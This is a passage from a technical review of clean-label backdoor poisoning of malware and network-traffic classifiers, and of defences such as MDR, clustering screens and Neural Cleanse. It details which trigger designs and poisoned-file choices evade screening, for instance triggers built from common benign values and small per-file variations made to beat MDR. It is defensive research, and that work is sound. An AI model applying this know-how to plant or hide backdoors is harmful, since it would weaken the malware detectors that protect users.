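Isolation Forest found the weak-influence trigger as easily as the rare one, perhaps because the weak-influence trigger may well use fairly rare values too. Its selection rule is meant to favour common values, but it adds up attributions over every file that has a given value, which penalises very common ones.

None of the methods helped against the Combined trigger. Isolation Forest removed 3.4% of the poisoned files and 3.0% of the clean ones, about what random deletion would achieve. The other two removed a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, so they raised the proportion of poisoned files in the training set.

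Small changes in attack success in these experiments probably don't mean much. On the neural network, HDBSCAN removed about half of the files with the rare-value trigger, yet attack success rose from 59% to 65%. Spectral signatures removed only 15% of the files with the Combined trigger, and success fell from 15% to 3%. Some of these changes are probably variation between training runs.

### Some triggers work without any poison

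A trigger made from typical benign values can make malware look benign even to an unpoisoned model. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, using a clean neural network trained on EMBER. A Combined trigger with four freely chosen features let 56% of malware evade the network, and one with 16 features let 81% evade it. The rare-value and weak-influence triggers had no effect until the attacker poisoned the training data.

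A reported success rate for a natural-looking trigger can therefore include ordinary evasion as well as the backdoor's effect. Severi and colleagues count any malware that the clean model caught before they added the trigger, so part of the 17% in the table might be evasion too. Removing every poisoned file from the training set would not prevent that evasion.

Tian and colleagues took the sparse approach much further. They looked for features where nearly all files have similar values, and placed the trigger in the part of the range where the fewest files fall. They also poisoned only benign files that looked unlike other benign files, reasoning that if a file already looks benign, the model can label it correctly without using the trigger and will learn little about the trigger from it.

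This attack got 99.8% of malware past the neural network using four features and 30 poisoned files, 0.01% of the benign training set. A screening method would have to be very precise to remove so few files. Severi and colleagues configured HDBSCAN to ignore any cluster smaller than 3,000 files. Isolation Forest might still catch the poisoned files, but removing 30 of them would not justify deleting 11,000 clean ones.

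The attacker in that experiment, however, could edit any feature and had full knowledge of the model and its training data. When Tian and colleagues limited the attack to editable features and transferred it from a neural network to LightGBM, it was fairly ineffective even with thousands of poisoned files.

They also tried eight existing defences. Five failed, and the others either damaged the classifier's performance or worked only on some datasets. They propose compressing the feature space so that it has fewer nearly empty regions, which made the models more robust and got some of the failed defences working. Compression leaves the attacker fewer places to hide a sparse trigger, but there is no obvious reason it would stop a trigger copied from common software.

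### Network traffic and a screen that uses the model's errors

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* that clean-label backdoors also work on intrusion classifiers. They used interpretability methods to select the trigger's features and built a stealthier version of the trigger with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how traffic features depend on each other. The generated traffic preserves those dependencies, so it looks more like real traffic.

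A year later, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, proposed a defence against both kinds of trigger. Unlike defences that repair a backdoored model by fine-tuning it on clean data, it doesn't require a set of samples that the defender already trusts. It works as follows:

1. Fit a decision tree to find the most important features, and keep only those (four for the network data).
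2. Cluster the samples labelled benign. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, because an attacker will want to insert as few samples as possible.
3. Train a model on that cluster plus all the malicious samples, then measure its loss (how wrong its predictions are) on each remaining cluster.
4. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, retrain, and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in.
5. Discard the rest, or overwrite their important features with values from the accepted samples.

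Poisoned clusters should come last. A model that hasn't learned the backdoor doesn't associate the trigger with benign traffic, so its loss on these clusters should stay high.

On botnet traffic, discarding the last 20% of clusters kept the attack's success rate between 0% and 6.45%, even with up to 5% of the data poisoned. However, the F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, fell as low as 86% in some settings, probably because the discarded clusters also contained rare but legitimate kinds of traffic. Overwriting features instead of discarding clusters kept the gradient boosting model's F1 score between 91% and 95%, but the attack succeeded up to 11% of the time.

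The screen let through more of the traffic carrying the generated trigger than of the traffic carrying the cruder one. But the generated trigger produced a weak attack, so the traffic that got through did limited harm. The generated trigger also fooled the neural network without any poisoning, much as the Combined trigger does with malware.

### Trigger values and file choice have separate effects

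In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that a trigger must be either strong and easy to find or discreet and weak, as had seemed true for several years. They compared eight ways of choosing the trigger's values while keeping its features fixed, with 17 features for EMBER's 2018 edition and 19 for the 64-bit Windows files in EMBER2024. Every comparison used a LightGBM classifier and a 1% poisoning rate.

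They also varied which benign files the attacker poisons. One option is to pick them at random. The other is to pick benign files that resemble malware, which follows the same reasoning as the selection method of Tian and colleagues. (Resemblance to malware has been a theme for a while. Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, poisoned the benign files closest to one particular malware sample in order to hide that sample, and *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2023) built a backdoor that protects only chosen malware families.)

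The table gives results for five of the eight methods when the attacker poisons malware-like files. Attack success rates are from before screening, and poison recall is for Isolation Forest on the top 32 features.

| Trigger values | Attack success, 2018 | Poison recall, 2018 | Attack success, 2024 | Poison recall, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.94% | 100% | 99.14% | 100% |
| Combined | 86.86% | 0% | 72.34% | 2.57% |
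| Weak-influence values that occur together | 79.33% | 1.13% | 98.85% | 10.34% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.74% | 6.33% | 92.73% | 29.09% |
| Values from a typical benign file | 42.66% | 0% | 67.19% | 0% |

With randomly chosen files, the attacks were much weaker. On the 2018 data, attacks using rare values succeeded 77.71% of the time and those using Combined values 46.87%. On the 2024 data, those rates fell to 15.74% and 7.24%, and none of the eight methods exceeded 17.43%. Someone who tested only random files on the 2024 data might reasonably conclude that the attacks had mostly stopped working.

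Poison recall changed far less: Isolation Forest found every poisoned file with rare values and almost none with Combined values, however the attacker selected the files. On the 2024 data, poisoning malware-like files raised the Combined trigger's success from 7% to 72%, but recall rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. The attack's success depended largely on which files were poisoned, while detection depended largely on the trigger values. An attacker can therefore improve either success or stealth without giving up much of the other.

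The 95th-percentile trigger is the most informative about how natural a trigger must look to evade screening. It takes a high but unremarkable value for each feature separately, so the combination may well not occur in any real program, yet Isolation Forest missed most of the files containing it. Isolation Forest splits on one feature at a time and so detects extreme individual values more readily than odd combinations, which suggests that a trigger may only need values that are each ordinary on their own.

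HDBSCAN and spectral signatures showed the same pattern. HDBSCAN found 64 to 77% of the files with rare or weak-influence values, and 27 to 44% of those with 95th-percentile values or weak-influence values that occur together. Spectral signatures showed a sharper contrast, finding 59 to 98% of the first group, whose triggers are conspicuous, and 1 to 10% of the second. Their recall on the first group was far better than the 16% that Severi and colleagues reported for spectral signatures, even though Utomo and colleagues removed only 2% of the data instead of 15%, possibly because they put the features on a common scale first. Without that step, file sizes and timestamps could dominate the main direction of variation just because their values are large.

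The exact percentages are uncertain because each is an average of three runs, and some vary widely between runs. The Combined trigger's 72.34%, for example, has a standard deviation of 17.51 points. Utomo and colleagues edited feature vectors and never produced working programs, so their results leave out any side effects of changing a real file. They also didn't retrain after screening to measure how much of each attack survived, although a screen that finds 0% of the poison can't have helped.

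### Making benign files look malicious

An attacker may not have enough malware-like benign files to poison, or may not know which features the detector uses. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *RAMP* by altering ordinary benign programs until the detector scores them as malware. They then add the trigger and submit the files, which antivirus engines should still label benign. The attacker must be able to query the detector and see its scores, but doesn't need its code or parameters.

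The attack targeted two neural networks, MalConv and a later variant called MalConvGCG, that read a file's raw bytes rather than a hand-built feature vector. The defender updates a trained network on newly collected files. With 1% of those files poisoned, a trigger on its own got 5% of malware past MalConv. Adding the reverse evasion step raised the average over five runs to 73% or 65%, depending on where in the file the extra bytes went. The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 90%, which individual runs reached but the averages didn't. On MalConvGCG, the average went from 10% to 14%, well within the variation between runs. Adding the same step to stronger, previously published triggers often brought success above 90% on both networks.

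The poisoned files mostly kept their benign labels. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 files of each type to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file. The files averaged about 0.5 detections each, and 1% reached the five detections that EMBER2024 requires for a malicious label. When they started from fragments of real malware instead, 97% of the files reached that threshold. A stricter labelling rule, such as the original EMBER requirement that no engine flag a benign file, would filter out more of the poisoned files.

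The evidence that the altered programs still work is weaker. All 2,000 sampled files had a valid structure, but Xin and colleagues didn't run any of them, reasoning that their changes shouldn't affect behaviour. That assumption is risky because much of the altered malware failed in the sandbox test by Severi and colleagues.

Of the defences tested against RAMP, Anti-Backdoor Learning is the closest to a training-data screen. It looks for samples that the model learns unusually quickly, because backdoored samples often have an easy shortcut to their label. RAMP makes its poisoned files hard to classify, so the model doesn't learn them unusually quickly. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated none of the 320 poisoned files on MalConv and eight on MalConvGCG, and it reduced the accuracy of both networks on clean files to 56% or less. Pruning inactive parts of the network lowered attack success by only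 about seven percentage points. A run-time test that mixes incoming files with benign content missed every triggered file.

Xin and colleagues didn't try Isolation Forest, clustering or attributions. Attributions would have been worth testing, because the files that make these attacks strong might also be the easiest to detect from explanations. If a poisoned file would look benign even without the trigger, a faithful explanation may attribute little of the verdict to the trigger. But if the rest of the file looks like malware, the trigger has to outweigh it, so its attributions should be large. A defender who screens explanations instead of feature values might then find even a trigger made of common values, provided the model used for the explanations has learned the backdoor.

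## Screening training data for groups of samples with the same suspicious explanation

Isolation Forest and the other early screens compare files by their feature values, so they miss triggers made of values that are ordinary on their own. MDR, the method in *Make Data Reliable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), compares files by their explanations. It looks for groups of files that are classified as benign because of the same few feature values, identifies which of those values make up the trigger, and removes every file that contains it.

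### How MDR finds a trigger

MDR needs the training set and a surrogate model for computing SHAP values. It works as follows:

1. Drop the features whose values barely vary across files.
2. Use SHAP to list each file's feature-value pairs that push strongly towards benign.
3. For every two files, count the pairs that appear on both lists. This count is their similarity.
4. Build a graph in which each file is a point and each link has the similarity as its weight. Divide the graph with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for communities of points that have stronger links to each other than to the rest.
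5. Take the pairs that hold each community together, write them into the feature vectors of malware, and run the model on the results. The community whose pairs lower the malware score most is the suspicious one.
6. Form combinations of that community's shared pairs and score each combination t.
7. Treat the combination with the highest score as the trigger, and remove every training file that contains it.

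The score in step 6 is a simple ratio:

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{\text{number of files inside the community that contain } t}{\text{number of files outside the community that contain } t}$$

For step 3, suppose one file's list contains linker version 9, five sections and no web addresses, and another's contains linker version 9, five sections and a certain timestamp. Their similarity is 2 because they share two entries. Comparing 300,000 files with one another this way would take about 45 billion comparisons, so a large collection needs a shortcut, such as an index of the files that share each feature-value pair.

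MDR doesn't depend entirely on SHAP being faithful. It uses SHAP to group the files, but step 5 tests directly whether a community's feature values can hide malware. If SHAP assigns importance to a feature the model doesn't use, pasting that feature's value into malware won't change the model's output.

However, harmless patterns can also pass the test in step 5, because some typical benign values lower malware's score even in an unpoisoned model. A community of clean programs built with a popular toolkit might therefore lower the score more than the poisoned community does, and MDR would then search the wrong files. Step 5 also selects a community even when there has been no attack, so a defender should first run MDR on data known to be clean and see how many files it deletes.

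### A scoring example with invented numbers

Suppose step 5 has picked a community of 100 files, 90 of them poisoned. The table shows the scores for two kinds of trigger the attacker might have used and for a harmless compiler default.

| Combination of pairs | Files inside the community | Files outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger made of rare values | 90 | 3 | 30 |
| Compiler default | 95 | 4,000 | 0.02 |
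| Trigger copied from 1,000 real benign files | 90 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

The compiler default is slightly more common than the rare trigger inside the community, but it is also common everywhere else, so it scores far lower. MDR therefore selects the rare trigger and deletes 93 files.

The copied trigger is much harder to find. It still scores higher than the compiler default, but lower than any harmless combination that is more concentrated in this community. For example, an unusual installer setting in 20 community files and 5 others would score 4. MDR would then delete those 25 files and leave at least 70 of the 90 poisoned ones in the training set. Even if MDR picked the right combination, it would delete 1,000 clean files along with the poisoned ones.

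The copied trigger's score also depends on the number of poisoned files. The trigger would score 6 if the community contained 6,000 poisoned files instead of 90, so it is easiest to miss when the attacker needs only a few.

The ratio can also fail when triggers are rare. If a combination never occurs outside the community, calculating the score means dividing by zero, so an implementation needs a rule for this case, such as adding one to the outside count. The ratio also favours combinations that are too specific. If 60 of the poisoned files share a linker version, and only one outside file has both that version and the trigger, the longer combination scores 60, higher than the trigger's 30. MDR would then miss 30 poisoned files, although a second run on the cleaned data might catch them.

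### What the tests of MDR covered

The abstract of *Make Data Reliable* reports a poison recall above 99.0% and a false-positive rate below 0.1% across two datasets and several attack conditions. The datasets were EMBER and Contagio, a collection of PDFs. According to the paper's code page, the EMBER experiments included unpoisoned data, triggers whose values the attacker picks separately, and the Combined trigger. Other experiments changed the surrogate model or the model the defender deploys.

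So Wang and colleagues did test the trigger that defeated the early screens, and a recall of 99% would be a very large improvement.

The low false-positive rate suggests that their Combined trigger was fairly rare in real software. MDR deletes every file that contains the combination it identifies, including clean files that contain it by coincidence. Among 300,000 clean benign files, a rate below 0.1% means fewer than 300 wrongly deleted files. Some Combined triggers on EMBER match thousands of clean files, so MDR would be very unlikely to remove nearly all the poison for one of those triggers without exceeding 0.1%.

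None of the listed experiments involves an attacker who knows about MDR. Such an attacker might vary the trigger slightly from file to file, because step 3 counts only exact matches. A tree model treats all values between two neighbouring split points alike, so two slightly different file sizes can have the same effect on the verdict without counting as a shared pair. The defender could group values into ranges, but this would produce more accidental matches.

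Another missing test is against the stronger form of the Combined attack, in which the attacker poisons benign files that resemble malware. Utomo and colleagues found this form far more effective but tested only the three older screens against it.

### Grouping by feature values and checking the loss

The 2024 defence by Severi and colleagues also looks for suspicious groups. It clusters benign-labelled samples and accepts the clusters with the lowest loss first. It makes less use of explanations than MDR because it ranks features once for the whole dataset and doesn't compute attributions for individual samples.

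The clustering algorithm, OPTICS, looks for dense regions and sets the number of clusters itself. One experiment on botnet traffic produced about 700 clusters, and other runs produced over 1,000. With so many, retraining after adding each cluster would be slow, so the defence adds 5% of the clusters at a time.

Severi and colleagues checked the reasoning on botnet traffic by training a separate model on the starting data plus each cluster in turn. They looked at the twenty clusters with the highest initial loss, one of which was poisoned. The loss on the poisoned cluster barely fell unless the model trained on that cluster itself, apparently because the model learned nothing about the trigger from ordinary benign traffic.

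This result led to a second way of choosing which clusters to treat. The defender records how much the loss on each cluster changes once the model has trained on it, and flags clusters as suspicious using a cutoff of two standard deviations, instead of setting aside the last 20%. The next table shows how this rule performed for a LightGBM model trained on a tenth of EMBER's labelled files. The defender either deleted the suspicious clusters or overwrote their important features with values from accepted files.

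| Trigger values | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | After deletion | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen separately | 0.5% | 24.53% | 5.60% | 19.46% |
| Chosen separately | 1% | 34.27% | 6.51% | 36.11% |
| Chosen separately | 2% | 59.42% | 6.38% | 47.22% |
| Chosen separately | 4% | 98.67% | 7.03% | Not reported |
| Combined | 0.5% | 3.89% | 1.37% | 19.86% |
| Combined | 1% | 9.09% | 1.84% | 36.04% |
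| Combined | 2% | 19.20% | 1.49% | 36.41% |
| Combined | 4% | 49.04% | 1.45% | Not reported |

Deletion worked well against both kinds of trigger, including the Combined one at a 4% poisoning rate. The results average only two runs per attack strategy, but the pattern is consistent. For triggers with separately chosen values, the simpler 80% cutoff gave similar results at most poisoning rates, but at 2% the attack still succeeded 21% of the time.

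On botnet traffic, the ranking reversed, and the 80% cutoff worked better than the loss rule. When at least 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the cruder trigger still succeeded 30 to 53% of the time after deletion under the loss rule, but at most 6.45% of the time after deletion under the 80% cutoff. A defender has no obvious way to know in advance which rule will suit a new dataset. One option is to plant a trigger in a copy of the training data, apply both rules, and see which removes it.

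The stealthier trigger generated with a Bayesian network was also more effective than its description as a weak attack suggests. Between 31% and 65% of its poisoned samples got past the 80% cutoff. With no defence in place, the attack succeeded against gradient boosting 30 to 62% of the time.

### How much accuracy the 2024 defence costs

For malware, deletion under the loss rule left LightGBM with an F1 score of about 98% and a false-positive rate between 2.0% and 2.4%. Overwriting gave a lower false-positive rate, between 1.65% and 1.84%.

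For botnet traffic, how much the screening hurt the classifier depended heavily on the type of model. The F1 scores of 86 to 97% that Severi and colleagues cite for the 80% cutoff are for gradient boosting. Their neural network scored only 46 to 65% after the same screening, and 11 to 32% of the poisoned samples remained in its training data. Those F1 scores are too low for practical use, even if the attack rarely succeeds. With the loss rule, gradient boosting kept F1 scores around 97%, but more of the attack got through.

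Severi and colleagues didn't compare their defence with MDR. The only earlier defence they knew of in cybersecurity was Nested Training, which trains an ensemble of models on different subsets of the data and needs no explanations. *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) applied it to EMBER and raised accuracy on triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2%. The method relies on poisoned samples being unusually sensitive to noise in their features. Severi and colleagues object that Nested Training takes a lot of computation and makes the classifier worse.

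It isn't clear how much MDR's explanations contribute. MDR has the best reported recall and can identify the trigger itself, which an analyst could look for elsewhere. But the other two defences also greatly reduced attack success without explaining individual files, and nobody seems to have run all three on the same poisoned data.

### How much trusted data is needed

Neither MDR nor the 2024 defence needs a collection of verified benign files. This is a major advantage because verifying software or traffic takes an expert. MDR does need malware vectors for step 5, but these are easy to supply because a clean-label attacker puts the trigger only into benign samples, so the malicious training samples should be free of it.

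Instead of requiring trusted benign data, the 2024 defence assumes that the largest cluster is clean. That cluster usually contained at least half of the training set. An attacker who could hide poison inside it would defeat the defence, as Severi and colleagues acknowledge in a later, shorter version of the paper. They didn't test this, but they think it would be difficult because the attacker would have to estimate where the data is densest and still keep the trigger effective.

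Defences that rely on verified data can need a lot of it. Selective Amnesia makes a neural network forget both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on clean samples. On botnet traffic, a clean set equal to 1% of the training data failed to stop the attack. With 5% (about 7,000 samples), attack success fell from 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't eliminate the backdoor.

A supposedly clean set may also contain poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, review image defences that assume 100 to 10,000 verified images. They cite an earlier study in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the verified set was poisoned. Professional annotators in that study missed over 86% of the clean-label poison, so even careful people can easily assemble a contaminated set. The same could happen with software files checked only with antivirus engines, because a poisoned file really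 is benign.

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses a small verified set that includes some confirmed poisoned images. It flags a training image if it resembles the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. In tests with attacks that use no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training data. A security company that has already caught one poisoning campaign would have confirmed poisoned samples. The idea is worth trying on malware, but SAGE measures resemblance with a network trained on a separate image collection, so a malware version would need an equivalent.

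### How many features to keep

The 2024 defence kept 4 of about 1,150 traffic features and 16 of 2,351 file features. If a defence keeps too many features, even poisoned samples look far apart, because they differ in everything except the trigger. If it keeps too few, it may leave out the trigger. Severi and colleagues suggest adjusting the number of features until the clustering produces a sensible number of groups.

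They also note that an attacker could build the trigger from features outside the top few. They expect such a trigger to be weaker, which seems right for most features, but the highly effective sparse triggers of Tian and colleagues are a worrying counterexample. A ranking based on clean files might place the features in those triggers very low, because nearly all files have similar values for them.

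MDR gives each file its own list of influential pairs instead of using a single ranking. But its first step drops low-variance features, which could remove a sparse trigger before SHAP is applied. Dropping the same features from the final classifier would solve the problem, since a model can't learn a trigger from features it isn't trained on. If the classifier needs those features, the defender should keep them in the screen too.

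### Deleting, overwriting or down-weighting suspicious samples

Deleting the suspicious group is the safest choice against the backdoor, but it also removes any legitimate samples in the group. This does the most harm when those samples are the only examples of a rare kind of software or traffic, because the retrained classifier may then treat that kind as malicious.

The advantage of overwriting is that the rest of each sample stays in the training set. It worked reasonably well for gradient boosting on botnet traffic. On EMBER at 1% poisoning, however, it raised the Combined attack's success rate to 36%, from 9% with no defence. Severi and colleagues don't explain the increase. One possible cause is that the defence draws a replacement for each feature separately, which creates many benign-labelled files with unnatural combinations of important values. The model may learn from these files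 that such combinations are benign, including when they appear in malware. Copying all the replacement values from one clean file would keep them consistent and be an easy way to test this explanation.

Down-weighting keeps a suspicious sample unchanged but makes the model's errors on it count for less during training. The papers on these defences didn't test it, but results at different poisoning rates give a rough idea of its effect. If flagged samples count for a tenth as much, 1% poisoning should act roughly like 0.1%. On botnet traffic without a defence, lowering the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced attack success only from 88% to 51%. The weight would therefore have to be very close to zero to stop the attack, and legitimate samples flagged by mistake would then contribute almost nothing to training either.

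Down-weighting makes more sense when the evidence against a group is weak, for example when MDR's best combination scores low and also appears in many files elsewhere. When a combination scores highly and hides malware in step 5, the defender should delete the files that contain it. If that would remove an entire kind of legitimate software, an analyst can restore a few examples after checking them by hand.

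## Searching a trained classifier for a hidden trigger

A company that has a malware classifier but not its training data cannot screen or delete training samples. It can still check whether one small part of an incoming file forces the classifier to label the file benign, or search the model for a trigger before deploying it. Researchers developed both approaches for image classifiers, and neither works on malware without substantial changes.

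### Cutting out the part that decides the verdict

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, look for attacks that occupy one small area of an image and work on any image, such as a sticker that makes a face recogniser see a particular person. To override the rest of the picture, that area must influence the network strongly, so an attribution method should highlight it. SentiNet checks each incoming image as follows:

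1. Split the image into segments and classify each one separately. Keep the two most confident classes other than the network's verdict on the whole image.
2. Use Grad-CAM, which turns gradients from a network's last layers into a coarse heatmap, to find the region behind the verdict.
3. Make heatmaps for the other two classes and subtract them, which gives further candidate regions. This helps when the first region covers both the sticker and the real face.
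4. Paste each region onto clean test images and count how many change to the suspicious class.
5. Paste the same shape filled with noise, and record the network's average confidence.
6. Flag the image if these two measurements are outliers compared with those for clean images.

Step 5 is needed because a large region can change a verdict just by covering the object. A trigger changes many verdicts, while noise of the same shape has little effect.

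SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks on average and correctly passed 95.36% of clean images. At the same error rate on clean inputs, a security company that checked a million clean files a day would get about 46,000 false alarms. Chou and colleagues argue that an attacker who makes the trigger less salient also makes it less effective, but this fails if the attacker can control the network's heatmap through training.

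*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) also starts from Grad-CAM, but it removes the highlighted region, fills the gap with plausible image content, and classifies the repaired picture. The system can still recognise a person who wears the trigger. Doan et al. also trained networks to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM. A strong penalty on the trigger's salience lowered both the networks' accuracy and the attack's success, and a weak one had little effect on how well *Februus* removed the trigger. The networks also became less confident, which could alert a defender.

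The nearest malware equivalent to SentiNet takes the feature values that push an incoming file most strongly towards benign, writes them into known malware, and counts how many verdicts change. MDR applies a similar test to groups of training files. Februus-style repair is harder to adapt, because removing the features that push an ordinary program towards benign may remove most of the evidence that it is benign, whereas a face is usually still recognisable with a patch missing.

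Both methods also work only once the attacker uses the trigger, so a buyer can't use them to check whether a model is safe to install.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion does not require an input that contains the trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reason that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one class, so forcing inputs into that class should take a much smaller change than forcing them into any other.

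They describe a possible trigger with a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

For each class y_t, Neural Cleanse then looks for the smallest mask that sends clean images x to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\bigl(y_t, f(x')\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

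The first term is the classification error when the desired answer is y_t. The second is the size of the mask, weighted by λ. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one trigger size per class. Neural Cleanse calculates an index for each class by dividing the distance between its trigger size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median of those distances). The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A trigger smaller than the median with an index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

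For example, suppose five classes need triggers of 15, 60, 70, 80 and 90 pixels. The median is 70. The distances from it are 55, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The first class has an index of 55 / (1.4826 × 10), or 3.7, so Neural Cleanse flags it.

The index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks tested and below 2 for the matching clean networks. The method also flagged 23 clean classes in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes.

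The recovered trigger isn't always the one the attacker planted. On a handwriting classifier, the search found a mask of size 12, while the real trigger had 16 pixels. On a face recogniser, it found a mask of size 311 in a different place from the real trigger, which had 3,481 pixels. A defender could use either mask to show that the model has a shortcut, but a filter looking for the recovered pattern might miss the attacker's version.

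### Why the outlier rule fails with two classes

Most security classifiers have only two classes, and the rule can never flag either of them. Suppose the search needs a features to make malware look benign and b features to make benign files look malicious, where a and b differ. The median is (a + b)/2, and both sizes lie |a − b|/2 from it. The median absolute deviation is therefore also |a − b|/2, and the index for each class is

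$$\frac{|a-b|/2}{1.4826\times|a-b|/2}=\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx 0.67$$

The index is the same whether the sizes are 20 and 21 or 1 and 1,000. It never reaches the cut-off of 2, and a cut-off below 0.67 would flag the class with the smaller trigger in almost every model, backdoored or not. (If the two sizes are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.)

Directly comparing the trigger sizes for the two classes doesn't work either. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to an Android classifier. In clean models, the search needed 21 features to make apps look benign but only 6 or 7 to make them look malicious. A defender who suspected the class with the smaller trigger would wrongly suspect the malicious class, even though these models had no backdoor.

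### Other obstacles in malware and traffic data

A trigger in a feature vector might combine a timestamp, a file size and a section count. These features have no shared location, so Grad-CAM has no region to highlight. Networks that read raw bytes, such as MalConv, are a partial exception because an attacker can put the trigger in one block of the file.

A mask value of 0.5 blends two colours in an image, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't, so Yang and colleagues rounded the mask to 0 or 1. They also allowed the search only to add features, as their own attack does, because removing code or permissions can break an app.

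Features that depend on each other are harder to handle, and only 17 of EMBER's features can change independently in a real file. An unrestricted search could easily return a combination that no program can have, and the defender would then reject a model over a weakness that nobody could exploit. Mask size is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort, since adding one function call may change several features while changing the timestamp changes one.

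Boosted trees rule out the optimisation itself. Without a useful gradient to follow, the search has to try changes and see what happens.

### Natural features that hide or mimic a trigger

Even with many classes, the size of a recovered trigger can mislead. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) points out that a search can push inputs into a class using either a planted trigger or the class's own natural features. A clean class with very distinctive features may need only a small change, so it looks backdoored. In a backdoored model, such a class can also keep the attacker's target class from standing out, because both need only small changes.

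Security classifiers can contain trigger-like feature sets that nobody planted. Neural Cleanse searches on clean Android models found sets that changed more than 99% of verdicts.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis make the search avoid each class's natural features. Their argument is simplest for a linear classifier whose weights for each class are a weighted sum of that class's training examples. If the search considers only inputs orthogonal to all the clean examples, every clean class scores exactly zero. The target class's weights also include poisoned samples, so it still gets a positive score from the part of those samples that is orthogonal to the clean examples. For neural networks, they approximate this by learning which internal features identify a class, typically from ten clean images, and penalising the search for using them.

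They added the penalty to several detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MMBD, which searches for an input on which one class outscores the others by the largest possible margin. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each figure is the percentage of correct decisions across ten models, with five runs on each.

| Detector | Clean models | Patch trigger | Image-warping trigger | Clean-label attack |
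|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 26% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse with penalty | 70% | 100% | 54% | 4% |
| MMBD | 86% | 82% | 90% | 30% |
| MMBD with penalty | 96% | 92% | 88% | 76% |

The last column is the closest to the malware setting, and Neural Cleanse is nearly useless there even with the penalty. The attackers in these tests also poisoned only as much data as they needed for a high success rate, which makes detection harder. Another detector, UNICORN, had a published detection rate of 95% at 5% poisoning, but its rate fell to 54% at 0.1%.

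The penalty may not help against the Combined trigger. The linear argument assumes that a poisoned sample isn't a combination of clean examples from the target class. This is reasonable when an attacker relabels an image from another class. But a clean-label attacker poisons benign files, and the Combined trigger adds only values that benign files already have, so the method could exclude much of the trigger along with the natural features.

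When Yang, Miller and Kesidis used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class, MMBD with the penalty still detected at least 90% of the backdoors. But they tested only image classifiers.

### A search restricted to editable features

A defender can search by trial and error instead of using gradients, and compare models instead of classes. The procedure below does both, but it is a proposal without published test results.

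1. List the features an attacker can change in a working file, and collect candidate values for each from real benign files.
2. Train 19 reference models of the same type on trusted data.
3. Choose several hundred malware samples that all 20 models detect, and set half of them aside.
4. Write each candidate value into the remaining samples, and update any features that depend on it. Measure how far the suspect model's malware score falls, minus the average fall in the reference models.
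5. Keep the 20 best values, try adding every other candidate to each, and keep the 20 best combinations. Repeat up to a limit of perhaps eight features.
6. Write the best combination into the malware set aside, and count how many more verdicts change in the suspect model than in the references.
7. Repeat the search with each reference model in the role of the suspect, and compare the results.

A clean suspect model that otherwise resembles the references has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest result. Subtracting the references' average in step 4 serves a similar purpose to the penalty on natural features, because typical benign values also lower the score in clean models.

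The computation is manageable. With 17 features, 20 values for each and 250 malware samples, the first round needs 85,000 predictions from each model, and later rounds need up to 1.7 million.

The search can miss a trigger that changes the score only when, say, four particular values appear together. Adding any one of them alone has no effect, so the search can't tell which values to keep. Attributions computed on clean files don't help, because none of those files contains the combination. Attributions are more useful once the search has found a candidate trigger, because the defender can then compute them for the altered malware and drop any values from the trigger that contribute little.

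A company with enough trusted data to train 19 good classifiers doesn't need the suspect one, but the reference classifiers might not have to be very good. MNTD, a detector that Yang and colleagues tested, trains "shadow" models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains a second classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their outputs on a set of queries. Although the shadow models were trained on only 2% of the clean training data, MNTD separated clean EMBER classifiers from ones backdoored with the Combined trigger at a 4% poisoning rate, with an AUC of 0.919. This is a strong result against a trigger that defeated the early data screens, though it took 4,608 shadow models and assumed that the defender knew which features an attacker could edit.

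### A backdoor that protects one malware family

All these searches assume that the same change works on nearly any input. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that trigger inversion works well for reusable patches but poorly when the trigger depends on the input.

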